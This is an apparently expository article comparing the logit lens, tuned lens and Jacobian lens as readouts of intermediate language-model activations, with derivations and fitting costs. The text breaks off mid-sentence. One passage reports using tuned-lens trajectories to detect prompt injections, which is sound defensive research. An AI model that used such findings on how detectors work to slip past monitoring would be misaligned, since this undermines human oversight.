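# Derivative-based and trained readouts of intermediate activations in language models

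## What an intermediate activation is and what it means to read it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It computes these probabilities in dozens of steps, and each step produces long lists of numbers, called intermediate activations, that people can't interpret directly. A readout, or lens, is a rule that turns one of these lists into a ranking of words. Researchers use readouts to find out what a model has computed partway through, including information that never appears in its answer.

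Researchers make a trained readout, such as the standard example, the tuned lens, by adjusting a rule until it predicts the model's final output from the internal state as closely as it can. They make a derivative readout by measuring how small changes to the internal state change the output, and averaging over many texts. The main example is the Jacobian lens. The two kinds of readout often give different words for the same internal state, which raises the question of what either can reveal about whether the model later uses what the readout shows.

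Given the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is", a model may produce the answer "red" in two steps, first identifying the planet as Mars and then retrieving the color of Mars. "Mars" is then an intermediate concept, which the model computes along the way but which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

### From the prompt to the prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt has ten common words, so a typical model handles it as ten tokens, each at its own position. At each position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. In the largest version of GPT-2, an early open model from OpenAI, this vector has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

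The vector starts out encoding little more than the token at its position. It then passes through a stack of layers (48 in that model), and each layer adds its own result to what is already there. If $h_{\ell}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is what the layer computes, then

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the stream as a channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. In each layer, attention brings in information from other positions, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at each position separately. Information flows only from left to right, so the vector at "fourth" can depend only on "the color of the planet fourth". The model can identify the planet from its full description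 only at "Sun" or "is".

An activation is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position. A prompt produces a grid of activations, one for each layer at each position, and a readout can give a list of words for each of them.

After the last layer, the model rescales the final activation (normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score, or logit, is the inner product of its row with the rescaled vector, so it is high when the two point in similar directions. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. At the position of "is", these probabilities form the next-token distribution, and "red" is the most likely next token if its logit is the highest.

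The model has no step that translates the activation at "is" into words at the intermediate layers, and nothing guarantees that a translation exists. If the activation does represent Mars, it does so as a direction in a space of thousands of dimensions, mixed in with information about grammar, position and much else.

### The logit lens

The simplest readout borrows the model's own last step. Adding up the updates from layer $\ell$ onwards gives the final output as

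$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big),$$

and the logit lens sets the sum to zero:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The logit lens shows which tokens the model would predict if every later layer contributed nothing. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, describes this as approximating the remaining layers by the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

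The logit lens works as well as it does because layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which tends to keep directions stable from one layer to the next. This stability isn't guaranteed. A network could rotate its vectors at every layer, undo the rotation later, and compute the same answers, but the logit lens would return gibberish throughout. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, gives a typical example from a small Gemma model with 34 layers and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers shown yield filler such as "been" and "not", "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

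The approximation is worst in early layers, where the most computation is still to come. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, identified several causes. First, the updates that the logit lens discards do not average out to zero. The model may depend on their average as a constant offset, and without it the unembedding receives a vector unlike any it normally handles. Second, the stream's representation drifts. The statistical relations among its coordinates change with depth, often sharply at the final layer, so a direction may mean one thing in the middle of the stack and another at the end. Third, a few coordinates vary far more than the rest and are spread unevenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, two of these coordinates appear at layer 4 and dominate the stream in all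 later layers.

Measuring the damage takes a way to compare probability distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $q$ from $p$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are the same, and it grows when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that $p$ favours. Suppose that "red" and "blue" are the only possible tokens, that the model's final distribution gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and that a readout gives them 0.5 each. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is about 0.28 bits. With $p$ and $q$ exchanged it is about 0.32, so the order matters, and Belrose and colleagues put the model's own distribution first.

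If an early layer's prediction differs from the final layer's on a single prompt, that doesn't show the readout is faulty, because the model has not finished its computation. Belrose and colleagues therefore averaged the predictions over a whole body of text. An unfinished but unbiased prediction should be too high for a given token about as often as it is too low, so the errors should cancel. The logit lens's errors did not cancel, and in GPT-Neo-2.7B its averaged prediction stayed around 4 to 5 bits from the model's averaged output in most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, are only 0.0068 bits apart. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token.

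Only some of the noise in early layers comes from the logit lens. A readout can return nonsense because it uses the wrong directions or because the model has not yet computed anything that can be named, and the output looks the same in both cases. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Jacobian lens, found that this lens was also noisy in roughly the first third of the model.

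### Affine maps and Jacobians

Both later readouts keep the unembedding and put a correction in front of it.

An affine map, $h \mapsto Ah + b$, multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. The matrix can rotate, stretch and mix the coordinates, while the added vector shifts every input by the same amount. If $A$ is the identity and $b$ is zero, the map changes nothing and the readout is the logit lens. With other values, $b$ can add the average contribution of the later layers, which the logit lens omits, and $A$ can map directions at layer $\ell$ to the corresponding directions at the final layer. The tuned lens learns an $A$ and $b$ for each layer by minimizing the KL divergence from the model's final distribution.

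A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. For a function that turns a vector $x$ into a vector $y$, the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial y_i/\partial x_j$, the rate at which the $i$-th output changes as the $j$-th input changes. The slopes usually depend on $x$. For example, the function $y = x_1x_2$ has the Jacobian $(x_2,\; x_1)$, so raising $x_2$ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03 when $x_1$ is 3 and leaves it unchanged when $x_1$ is 0.

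For a language model, the input is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the output is the final activation at the same or another position $t'$. A small change $\delta$ to the input then changes the output by approximately

$$\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

*REVEAL* (2026), a paper on the internal states of AI agents, notes that the derivative is zero for positions before $t$ because a position cannot attend to later ones. If $\delta$ is a small push in the direction that stands for Mars, the product of the derivative and $\delta$ gives the resulting shift in the final activation. Ignoring normalisation, multiplying this shift by $W_U$ shows which tokens' logits rise and which fall.

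The Jacobian varies from prompt to prompt, just as the slopes of $x_1x_2$ vary from point to point. The Jacobian lens averages these Jacobians into one matrix per layer, and the tuned lens also uses one fixed map per layer for all texts. Both methods therefore use a single map to approximate layers whose behaviour depends on the prompt.

### Three meanings of "used later"

If a readout of a middle layer at "is" shows "Mars" or "red", the claim that the activation holds something the model will use later could mean at least three different things.

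*Predictability* is the weakest. It means that someone can predict the final output from the activation. Trained readouts are fitted only to predict the output accurately. But an activation can predict an outcome even if the model doesn't use the information behind the prediction. Suppose the activation so far encodes only that the answer should be a colour and that the question mentions a planet. If "red" is the most likely answer in such cases, a trained readout could output "red" before the model has identified any planet. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier findings that probes (small models that researchers train on activations) can pick up features with no bearing on the network's own performance, and they ran causal experiments on the tuned lens for this reason. Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens's training objective "correlational rather than causal".

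*Average influence* means that changing the activation in a certain direction would change the model's outputs, on average over many contexts. Derivative readouts are meant to measure this. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian of a single prompt mixes a general tendency to put a concept into words with how that prompt uses the concept, so they average to keep the general tendency. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), a mathematical study of the method, similarly describes the result as what an activation tends to make the model say across contexts rather than in one.

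The Jacobian lens measures a narrow causal effect. When "Mars" ranks high in the lens, the activation contains a component that generally makes the model more likely to say "Mars", now or later in the text. The example instead requires that the component make the model say "red". Whether the same component has both effects must be tested on the model, because the definition of the lens doesn't imply it.

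*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians being averaged. For example, the slope of the product $x_1x_2$ with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$. If $x_1$ is $+1$ in half of all contexts and $-1$ in the other half, the average slope is zero, although $x_2$ affects the product in every context. If $x_1$ is instead 1 in nearly all contexts but 0 in the current prompt, the average slope is close to 1, although $x_2$ has no effect in that prompt.

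Most readers have *reliance* in mind, the claim that the model uses what the activation holds about Mars to reach "red" on this prompt. Only intervening on the activation while the model runs on this prompt tests that claim. A researcher changes the Mars component of the activation, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the answer with the original. Replacing the component with another planet's is more informative than deleting it, because deletion may change the answer simply by disrupting the computation. If substituting Neptune changes the answer to "blue", the model was using the planet's identity. If the answer doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

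The slope at this one prompt describes the effect of a very small push, so it cannot fully replace the experiment. A later layer might barely respond to a small push but respond strongly when the whole component is removed.

Average influence and reliance can differ in real models. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the activations changed the language the model named but not its continuation of the text.

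Researchers do not always observe the distinction. Barez and colleagues write that the Jacobian lens aims to show what the model is computing internally, as opposed to what it is about to predict. But the lens relies on an average over other texts, which cannot establish what the model is computing on the text at hand. Barez and colleagues are more cautious when they summarize these methods, writing that the methods reveal what can be decoded from a representation but leave open whether the model later uses it.

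### Chronology

In 2020, a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, applying GPT-2's unembedding to its intermediate layers and finding that the distributions converged fairly steadily on the final answer. The method did poorly on the GPT-Neo models, and in 2021 nostalgebraist proposed a version that keeps the last layer in place, which only partly helped. Belrose and colleagues published the tuned lens in 2023. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026, with open code and a public demonstration on open models. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* appeared in August 2026, and *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* in October.

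## How the two readouts are computed

### Training the tuned lens

The tuned lens puts one affine map in front of the model's own last step. For an activation at layer $\ell$,

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

If the residual stream has $d$ entries, $A_\ell$ is a $d \times d$ matrix and $b_\ell$ is a vector of length $d$. Belrose and colleagues call the pair a translator and train one for each layer.

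Each translator starts as the identity map, so at the beginning of training the tuned lens gives the same words as the logit lens. The model then processes ordinary text. At each position it produces its final distribution $p$, and the translator turns the activation at layer $\ell$ into a distribution $q_\ell$. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to reduce the average KL divergence between the two, which splits into two terms:

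$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_\ell)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_v p(v)\log q_\ell(v)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)\Big].$$

The second term depends only on the model, so the translator can change only the first, which is smallest when $q_\ell$ matches $p$ as closely as an affine map allows. Training does not use the word that actually comes next in the text. Belrose and colleagues point out that this avoids a known problem with probes, since a translator trained on the true next word could learn things that the model itself has not learned.

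The slope of the loss with respect to the score of a token $v$ is $q_\ell(v) - p(v)$. Suppose that at "is" in the prompt about the fourth planet, a half-trained translator gives "Mars" a probability of 0.3 while the model's final distribution gives it 0.001. The slope is then 0.299, and the next training step lowers the score of "Mars". The loss does not reward a translator for showing a word that the model computes but does not output next. "Mars" can still appear in the readout, because the same matrix must also work in texts where the model is about to output "Mars", and an affine map may be unable to distinguish the two cases.

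Training leaves the model's layers, normalisation and unembedding unchanged. Earlier researchers studying image classifiers trained a separate output layer at each depth. For the largest GPT-2, that would take about 80 million parameters per layer, compared with 2.6 million for a translator. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new unembedding takes considerably more steps and larger batches than training a translator, and often produces worse predictions.

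Freezing the model also reduces the computation needed for training, since the gradient for each translator passes back only through the normalisation and the unembedding. For the GPT-Neo models, the readout also included the last transformer layer, so the gradient passes through that layer too. The training text came from the validation sets of the models' own pretraining data where available, and otherwise from the Pile, a large public corpus. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens, or about 65.5 million tokens. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence from Vicuna's output.

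Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens mainly to prediction trajectories, the sequences of predictions from one layer to the next. Halawi and colleagues had used the logit lens to show that when the worked examples in a prompt carry wrong labels, predictions from earlier layers are often more accurate than the final one. The logit lens predicts too poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo for this test. With the tuned lens, accuracy in three such models peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

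Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to detect prompt injections, instructions that an attacker plants in a prompt to override the user's. They fed the trajectories of Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks into standard outlier detectors. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks, but on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, it reached only 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler detector, which measures how unusual a middle-layer activation is, did at least as well on eight of the nine tasks, so the lens added little for this purpose.

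They also estimated an example's difficulty by counting how many layers it takes for the model's top prediction to stop changing. On all 11 tasks they reported, this depth correlated with how late in training the model had settled on its answer, with coefficients from 0.16 to 0.66. All of these applications concern the model's eventual answer, which the loss trains the lens to predict. They tested whether the model relies on what the lens reads only in their causal experiments, which used a method called causal basis extraction to find influential directions.

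### Trained maps with other targets

A trained readout does not have to aim at the next token. Din and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that Belrose and colleagues describe as simultaneous with theirs and relatively similar. Their linear shortcut maps come from least squares, which chooses the matrix $A$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A h_\ell - h_{\mathrm{later}}\|^2,$$

where $h_{\mathrm{later}}$ is a later activation of the same model. The squared distance counts an error in any coordinate equally, whether or not it affects the words that come out. KL divergence counts an error only if it changes the probabilities of words. A direction that the model uses internally but that hardly affects the next word can therefore matter to the shortcut map and be almost irrelevant to the tuned lens.

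The future lens (Pal and colleagues, 2023) uses an activation to predict words at later token positions. An activation that contributes nothing to the next word may still help predict the word after that.

### Averaging the Jacobian

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens for short, also has one matrix per layer, but no optimiser adjusts it. Its entries are average derivatives:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

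The average runs over source positions $t$, over target positions $t'$ from $t$ to the end of the prompt, and over prompts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, sampled from text that resembles pretraining data.

The matrices come from backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing derivatives in neural networks. One backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number with respect to every activation that feeds into it. The published pseudocode amounts to the following.

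1. Run a prompt forward through the model and store the activations at every layer and position.
2. Choose one coordinate $i$ of the target vector $z$ (by default the final activation) and add up its values over all positions.
3. Run one backward pass from that sum. This gives its derivative with respect to the activation at every layer and every position.
4. At each layer, average the derivatives over positions. The result is row $i$ of that layer's matrix for this prompt.
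5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the $d$ coordinates, which completes the matrices for all layers.
6. Do the same for the other prompts and average the matrices entry by entry.

For a single prompt with $T$ tokens, row $i$ is therefore

$$J_\ell^{(\mathrm{prompt})}[i,:] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\frac{\partial z_{t',i}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

The inner sum can start at $t$ because the derivatives for earlier positions are zero.

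The pseudocode sums over target positions, while the formula for $J_\ell$ appears to average over them. *REVEAL* also describes the official code as summing over targets, then averaging over sources and contexts. For example, take a model with two positions and a single-entry stream, where $z_1 = 2h_1$ and $z_2 = 3h_1 + h_2$. The sum $z_1 + z_2$ has slope 5 with respect to $h_1$ and slope 1 with respect to $h_2$, so the pseudocode returns their average, 3. Averaging over the three source-target pairs, which have slopes 2, 3 and 1, gives 2.

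The two results always differ by the factor $(T+1)/2$, which is 1.5 here and 64.5 for prompts of 128 tokens. Normalisation rescales its input to a standard size, which removes this factor, so the readout is the same. Averaging over each source's targets first and then over sources would give 1.75. In a real model, this would change the relative weight of near and distant effects, which normalisation could not undo.

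In most pairs, the target position comes after the source position. A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs, and the two positions are the same in only 128 of them, or 1.6 percent. Individual effects on the same position may be much larger than effects on later positions, so this percentage does not measure their share of the final matrix. But it does show how different the matrix is from the tuned lens, which is fitted only to the distribution at the activation's own position.

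The text of the prompt also stays fixed during the calculation. The derivatives include only effects that pass through the network as it processes the original text. If changing an activation at one position would make the model write a different word, the derivatives do not include that word's effect on the rest of the passage.

Published lenses differ in which layer they target and which token positions they include. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues targeted the penultimate layer by default, because including the last layer sometimes added noisy artifacts to the readout. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, a lens for an open model, targets the final layer. It also skips the first 16 positions of each prompt, as do several other open lenses. The first tokens of a text often act as attention sinks, meaning that later positions attend to them heavily regardless of their content.

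*JLence*, an independent reimplementation for Qwen and Gemma models, includes three checks on the arithmetic. With the identity in place of $J_\ell$, its J-lens reproduces the logit lens exactly. At the last layer, where each activation affects only itself, the average over pairs equals the identity matrix times $2/(T+1)$, as expected. For the third check, the program nudges an activation slightly up and slightly down, measures the difference in the output, and compares the result with $J_\ell$. The two agreed to within about 0.5 to 2 percent. These checks show that the code computes the average derivative correctly, but they don't test whether the average derivative describes a given activation well.

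### From the matrix to a list of words

Many models use RMS normalisation, which divides a vector by its typical size $r$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Writing these factors as a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ and the unembedding row for token $w$ as $u_w$, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) derives the direction

$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^{\top}\,\Gamma^{\top} u_w,$$

whose inner product with the activation ranks the tokens. This direction is the lens vector for $w$. The division by $r$ affects all tokens equally, so it leaves the ranking alone. The same algebra for the tuned lens gives

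$$\mathrm{score}(w) \;\propto\; \langle A_\ell^{\top}\Gamma^{\top} u_w,\; h_\ell\rangle + \langle \Gamma^{\top} u_w,\; b_\ell\rangle.$$

The second term does not depend on the activation, so a tuned lens can favour some tokens at every position, whatever the model has computed there. The J-lens has no such term, so a token scores above zero only if the activation has a positive component along its lens vector.

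In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens differs from the logit lens mainly by an added constant, the bias. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses over roughly the first third of the model and found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity there. When they removed the bias, the divergence between the two readouts fell almost to zero. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because an identity matrix still passes the activation on to the unembedding. Their measurement supports the narrower claim that training improved on the logit lens in these layers only by adding a constant, which carries no information about the prompt.

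### Why one prompt is not enough

In the example, a small push along the Mars direction at "is" might mainly raise the score of "red", since the model is retrieving the planet's colour. The same push might raise "rover" or "orbit" in an article about space probes, and "Jupiter" in a list of planets. A lens built from the first prompt alone could map the Mars direction to "red". Averaging over many unrelated texts should largely remove these context-specific effects and leave the direction's general tendency to raise the score of "Mars".

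How much washes out depends on the corpus. If most of its texts used a concept in the same way, the average would keep that use. The choice of texts is therefore part of the lens's definition, although Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful gain from the alternative selections they tried.

Averaging also reduces ordinary sampling error. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a LessWrong post about engineering the method, measured this on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 layers). The true average is unknown, so the post compared matrices fitted on two separate sets of prompts. Each matrix equals the true average plus its own error, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the errors. These varied inversely with the square root of the number of prompts, so ten times as many prompts cut the error by a factor of about three. The error at layer 4 was about four times that at layer 20, so by the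 same rule layer 4 needs about 16 times as many prompts for equal accuracy.

A useful lens needs far fewer than 1,000 prompts. In tests on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses, and that adding more improved it modestly. More prompts bring the estimate closer to the true average, but they don't reduce the difference between that average and the Jacobian of any particular prompt.

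### Earlier uses of the Jacobian

Gurnee and colleagues credit the idea of averaging to Hernandez and colleagues, who studied how models retrieve facts about a subject. For a single relation, such as the capital of a country, those researchers took a handful of examples and computed the Jacobian of the attribute's representation with respect to the subject's. The mean of these Jacobians closely approximated the model's own mapping from subjects to attributes. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) writes the operator as

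$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i,$$

with one Jacobian $J_i$ for each example.

The arithmetic is the same as in the J-lens, but the examples are different, and the average keeps what they have in common. If every prompt asks for a capital, they all share the step from country to capital, so the matrix takes "France" towards "Paris". In a general corpus, few texts ask for capitals, and that step mostly averages out. An operator fitted to questions about the colours of planets should likewise take "Mars" to "red", whereas the J-lens is meant to return "Mars". Whether averaging produces a matrix that names concepts therefore depends on the contexts chosen.

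Many other methods use the Jacobian of a single input, without averaging over inputs. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) differentiates the final activation with respect to each input token to find which tokens influenced a prediction. Computing the full matrix would take $d$ backward passes, but measuring influence along one output direction $v$ requires only the product $v^{\top}J$, which takes one pass. The length of that vector is the token's influence score. The method therefore scores the tokens in the prompt, whereas a lens ranks tokens from the whole vocabulary.

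*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs a linear map that exactly reproduces the network's output on one input. It freezes the parts of the network that vary with the input, such as gates, at their values on that input, which leaves a linear map. The function $y = x_1x_2$ from the previous section shows how this differs from an ordinary derivative. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 2$, the output is 6. If $x_1$ is a gate and stays fixed at 3, the map is $y = 3x_2$, which also gives 6. The ordinary Jacobian at that point is $(2,\;3)$, and multiplying it by the input gives $2\cdot3 + 3\cdot2 = 12$.

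The Jacobian accurately gives the effect of small changes, but recovering the output itself requires adding a constant of $-6$. The J-lens applies ordinary Jacobians to whole activations and adds no constant, so it would not generally reproduce the model's output even with a single prompt's Jacobian. Averaging makes it less accurate on any one prompt but allows a single matrix per layer to be used for every text.

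### What fitting costs

Computing a J-lens takes $d$ backward passes per prompt. The same passes cover all layers, so computing the lens for an early layer also produces the lenses for later ones. On GPT-2 Medium, where $d$ is 1,024, *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports 22.4 seconds per prompt on one L4 graphics processor. A lens from 100 prompts took 40 minutes, and the full 1,000 would take between six and seven hours. For *jspace-lenses*, a collection of open lenses, a model with 1.3 billion parameters took about nine minutes per prompt on a laptop, and the computation was stopped after 40 prompts. For the largest models, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes a lens from 10 prompts as feasible.

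Fitting a tuned lens takes more text than fitting a J-lens but less computation per token. The tuned lens uses 65.5 million tokens, 512 times the 128,000 used for a standard J-lens. But fitting a J-lens for GPT-2 Medium involves passing each token backwards through the network 1,024 times, for a total of 131 million token passes, and this number grows with $d$. Fitting the tuned lens involves processing each token forwards once, without differentiating through the frozen layers below the readout.

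A program can compute part of the J-lens with less computation than the full lens requires. To get the lens vector of one word, it needs only one backward pass per prompt, starting from that word's unembedding row. *JLence* uses this shortcut to make steering directions. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* similarly computes the effect of pushing along one chosen direction in a fixed number of passes, without building the full matrix.

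A different collection, also called *jspace-lenses*, estimates the whole matrix for Llama 3.1 8B from random projections. The method draws a random vector $g$ whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and computes $g^{\top}J$ with one backward pass. It then forms $g\,g^{\top}J$, which equals $J$ on average because $g\,g^{\top}$ averages to the identity matrix. The collection uses 32 projections per prompt instead of 4,096 passes, a 128-fold reduction. This adds random error to each prompt's estimate, which averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces but doesn't remove.

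Researchers fit each lens once for each version of a model. *U-Space* notes that fitting requires only unlabelled text and does not depend on the task the lens is later used for. After fitting, applying either lens takes nearly the same amount of computation as applying the logit lens, because most of the computation goes into comparing the result with every word in the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Medium, the extra matrix adds about 2 percent to the computation for a readout. A readout over the full vocabulary at one layer takes about 17 percent as much computation as the model's forward pass for one token. Checking for 1,000 chosen words at five layers takes under 2 percent as much as the forward pass.

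### Differences besides the derivative

Gurnee and colleagues write that using a mean Jacobian, rather than a trained predictor as in the tuned lens, is important to their results. But replacing one published lens with the other changes several things at once. If the tuned lens shows "red" where the J-lens shows "Mars", the cause could be that one lens was built from derivatives and the other from a fit. It could equally be that the tuned lens targets only the next token, that its loss penalises words the model is not about to say, or that its bias favours likely answers. Comparing the two standard lenses can show which is more useful for a given purpose, but a researcher has to change one thing at a time to find out which difference is responsible.

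| | Tuned lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model's next-token distribution at the activation's own position | Final (or penultimate) activations at the same position and all later ones |
| Bias term | One learned vector per layer | None |
| Loss | KL divergence from the model's final distribution | None; the matrix is an average of derivatives |
| Data in the original paper | About 65.5 million tokens, in chunks of 2,048 | 128,000 tokens, in 1,000 prompts of 128 |
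| Computation | 250 training steps, normally with no backward pass through the model's layers | $d$ backward passes through the layers for each prompt |
| Example of fitting time | Under an hour for all layers on eight A40 processors | Six to seven hours for GPT-2 Medium on one L4 processor, with 1,000 prompts |

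## When an average derivative and a fitted map agree, and why they part

If the tuned lens and the J-lens differed only in where their matrices come from, the tuned lens would be a matrix fitted to the same final activations that the J-lens uses, by minimizing squared error. Would that matrix equal the average Jacobian?

According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, the average derivative and the fitted map would agree if activations followed a Gaussian (normal) distribution. Its proof is correct for an output that depends on only one activation. In a language model, the output also depends on activations at other positions, so the two matrices can differ even when every activation is Gaussian.

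### Stein's lemma

It is easiest to start with a single number $h$ in place of the activation and a single output $y = f(h)$. The straight line $wh + b$ with the smallest average squared error has the slope

$$w^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)},$$

where the covariance is the average product of the two quantities' deviations from their means. For vectors, the corresponding matrix is

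$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

Computing it takes only pairs of activations and outputs. Nobody has to differentiate the model, or even know how $y$ arises from $h$.

The average derivative looks like a different kind of quantity, but integration by parts connects the two. If $h$ has the density $p(h)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh = -\mathbb{E}[f(h)\,s(h)],$$

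where $s(h) = p'(h)/p(h)$ is the slope of the log density, which statisticians call the score. The identity holds for any reasonably smooth density, provided that $f$ does not grow so fast that the boundary terms survive. It replaces an average of slopes with an average of function values, weighted by the score.

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the score is the straight line $-(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Substituting it gives

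$$\mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)} = w^*.$$

This is Stein's lemma, named after the statistician Charles Stein. The same steps for vectors show that the average Jacobian equals $W^*$.

The function $y = h^3$ provides a check. Its derivative is $3h^2$. If $h$ is a standard normal variable, the average of $h^2$ is 1 and the average of $h^4$ is 3. The average derivative is therefore 3, and the fitted slope, which is the average of $hy = h^4$ divided by the average of $h^2$, is also $3/1 = 3$. Both methods give the same line, even though the best straight line leaves 40 percent of the variance of $y$ unexplained.

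Gurnee and colleagues describe $J_\ell$ as the average linear map from directions at layer $\ell$ to their final-layer counterparts. An average of local maps need not be the best single map, but by Stein's lemma, it equals the least-squares slope $W^*$ when the activations are Gaussian. The least-squares readout also has an offset, $b^* = \mathbb{E}[y] - W^*\mu$, which the J-lens omits, so even in the Gaussian case the two would match only up to this constant.

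### Activations that are not Gaussian

The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal distribution. With scale 1, its density is $\tfrac12 e^{-|h|}$, the average of $h^2$ is 2, and the average of $h^4$ is 24. For $y = h^3$, the average derivative is now $3 \cdot 2 = 6$, while the fitted slope is $24/2 = 12$.

In one dimension, the average derivative and the least-squares slope are both weighted averages of the same local slopes. The average derivative weights each value of $h$ by how often it occurs. Least squares gives more weight to values far from the mean, because an error in the line's slope causes the largest prediction errors there. For this Laplace distribution, it multiplies the frequency weight by $(1+|h|)/2$, so a slope at $h = 5$ gets three times the weight it has in the average derivative, and a slope near zero gets about half. The cubic is steepest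 in the tails, so the fitted slope is higher than the average derivative.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* gives an exact formula for the gap. Let $r(h)$ be the difference between the actual score and the score of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. For a single number, the gap is

$$w^* - \mathbb{E}[f'(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - \mathbb{E}[y])\,r(h)\big].$$

The same formula holds for vectors, with $W^*$ and the average Jacobian $\mathbb{E}[J_f]$ in place of the slopes and $r(h)$ as a row vector.

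In the Laplace example, the score is $-1$ for positive $h$ and $+1$ for negative $h$, so $r(h) = h/2 - \mathrm{sign}(h)$. The average of $h^3 r(h)$ is $12 - 6 = 6$, which is the gap found above. The paper also derives an upper bound on the gap from the spread of the output and the average size of $r$. Here the bound is about 19, roughly three times the true gap.

If $f$ is linear, its derivative is the same everywhere, so the average derivative equals the fitted map for any distribution of activations. The two matrices differ only when the activations are non-Gaussian and the later layers are nonlinear.

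*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* objects that the Gaussian form of Stein's lemma does not apply to transformers, because their activations are heavy-tailed and include a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The objection is sound; in Pythia 12B, for example, two coordinates dominate the residual stream. The matrices are therefore not guaranteed to agree, but they may still be close, because the difference also depends on how strongly the later layers curve along the heavy-tailed directions.

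*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* estimates the errors layer by layer in Qwen3-8B, an open model. Both the error from curvature and the error from non-Gaussian activations shrink as the source layer approaches the target layer. The paper uses this result to explain why early J-lens readouts are noisy. The trend fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the computation between the two layers gets closer to the identity as they approach each other, and almost any account of the approximation would then predict smaller errors.

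The paper's formula for the total error also has a flaw. It reads

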